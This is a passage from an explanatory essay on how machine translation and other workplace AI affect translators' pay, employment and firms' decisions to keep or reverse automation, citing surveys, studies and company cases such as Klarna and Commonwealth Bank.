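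Who benefits depends on the pay rate. Agencies usually pay translators by the word, and they pay less per word for post-editing. A translator who works 74% faster earns the same per hour if the agency pays 57% of the full rate. At half the full rate, the average translator in that test would lose 13% of their hourly income. The translator whose speed increased least would lose 40%, while the one whose speed increased most would earn 16% more. An agency that sets one rate for everybody leaves some translators much worse off, especially those with difficult texts or poor drafts, like the freelancer mentioned earlier.

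Experiments can miss this effect because they fix the pay in advance. Before the study on consultants, Merali gave 300 professional translators language models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by about 12% and raised earnings per minute by about 16%. In the market, an agency that learns the work has become faster can cut translators' rates, and the saving then goes to the agency or its clients.

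In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work to it, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) looked at employment instead. They compared parts of the United States with different levels of Google Translate use between 2010 and 2023, and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where use grew faster. They estimate that by the end of the period the country had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than it would have had otherwise. This suggests a gradual loss of new jobs, like the missing white-collar jobs of 2026, rather than a mass dismissal that an employer could later regret.

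Companies have also moved translation away from outside suppliers. Klarna credited generative AI with saving $10 million on marketing tasks, including translation, image production and data analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI*. Siemiatkowski's 2025 promise that customers would have a human was about customer service, where customers had noticed the difference between AI and people.

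### Where people still pay for human translation

Much machine translation does not replace a human translator. When eBay began automatically translating listings for buyers in Latin America, American sellers' exports there rose noticeably. No seller would have hired someone to translate a listing for a second-hand camera, and a buyer who can see the photograph can tolerate an awkward description. Machine translation has brought a great deal of this kind of benefit, which translators' incomes do not reflect.

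Buyers still pay for human work where a mistake would be expensive or somebody has to take responsibility. American immigration authorities require translators to certify that their translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. A 2024 US health regulation requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts, such as those that affect a patient's rights.

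Publishers also still commission people to translate literature, where style is part of what the reader buys, though this is starting to change. In 2024, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI translation for fewer than ten novels. It chose commercial fiction, excluded literary titles and planned to have an editor work on the text.

Most buyers of translation cannot read both languages, so they find its quality hard to judge. Even experts can be misled by how they test it. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues (2018) then showed whole articles instead of single sentences to professional translators, who preferred the human versions. The machine had made mistakes that showed only when sentences were read together, such as translating the same name in different ways. Newer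 models handle whole documents and probably avoid most of these mistakes, but a buyer who checks only a few sentences can still miss them.

### Lasting replacement and reversal compared

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both corrected their claims to need fewer people than they did, but they kept using AI. The work that stayed automated was routine and high-volume, and a person could take over when the AI failed. A firm that offers this handover can let its AI be wrong fairly often, because a customer who asks for help has already noticed the error. The handover does little good when customers don't know that an answer is wrong, as happened with the Air Canada passenger.

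Firms also reversed course only when somebody could make them notice the problem. Klarna's customers could take their business elsewhere, and the bank's employees had a union and a tribunal, but freelance translators have neither. An agency can send a translator fewer texts, or pay less for each, without having to announce a redundancy or apologise for one. The readers of a poor translation may be in another country and not know who chose the software. Replacement can therefore last either because the AI is good enough or because its errors affect people who cannot object.

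In programming, firms have kept AI where tests can catch a bad change and a revert can undo it. Because these errors are easy to correct, it is reasonable to accept more of them. The savings are less secure where the harm comes slowly, as it does with code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

The known cases are a poor guide to how often replacement fails. Firms announce savings when they want to impress investors or sell a product, but they seldom announce that they have hired people back. A union made the Commonwealth Bank case public, and most workplaces affected by AI have no union to publicise a mistake. But journalists are also more likely to report a famous company's failure than a chatbot that works adequately. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

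Most of the decisions also involved much weaker models than firms can buy now. Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024, and the programmers in METR's first trial used the tools of early 2025. A firm whose problem was wrong or unhelpful answers might well succeed if it tried again today. A better model would not have helped a bank that mistook nine people's work for that of 45, and its strong performance in a demonstration could make that mistake more likely.
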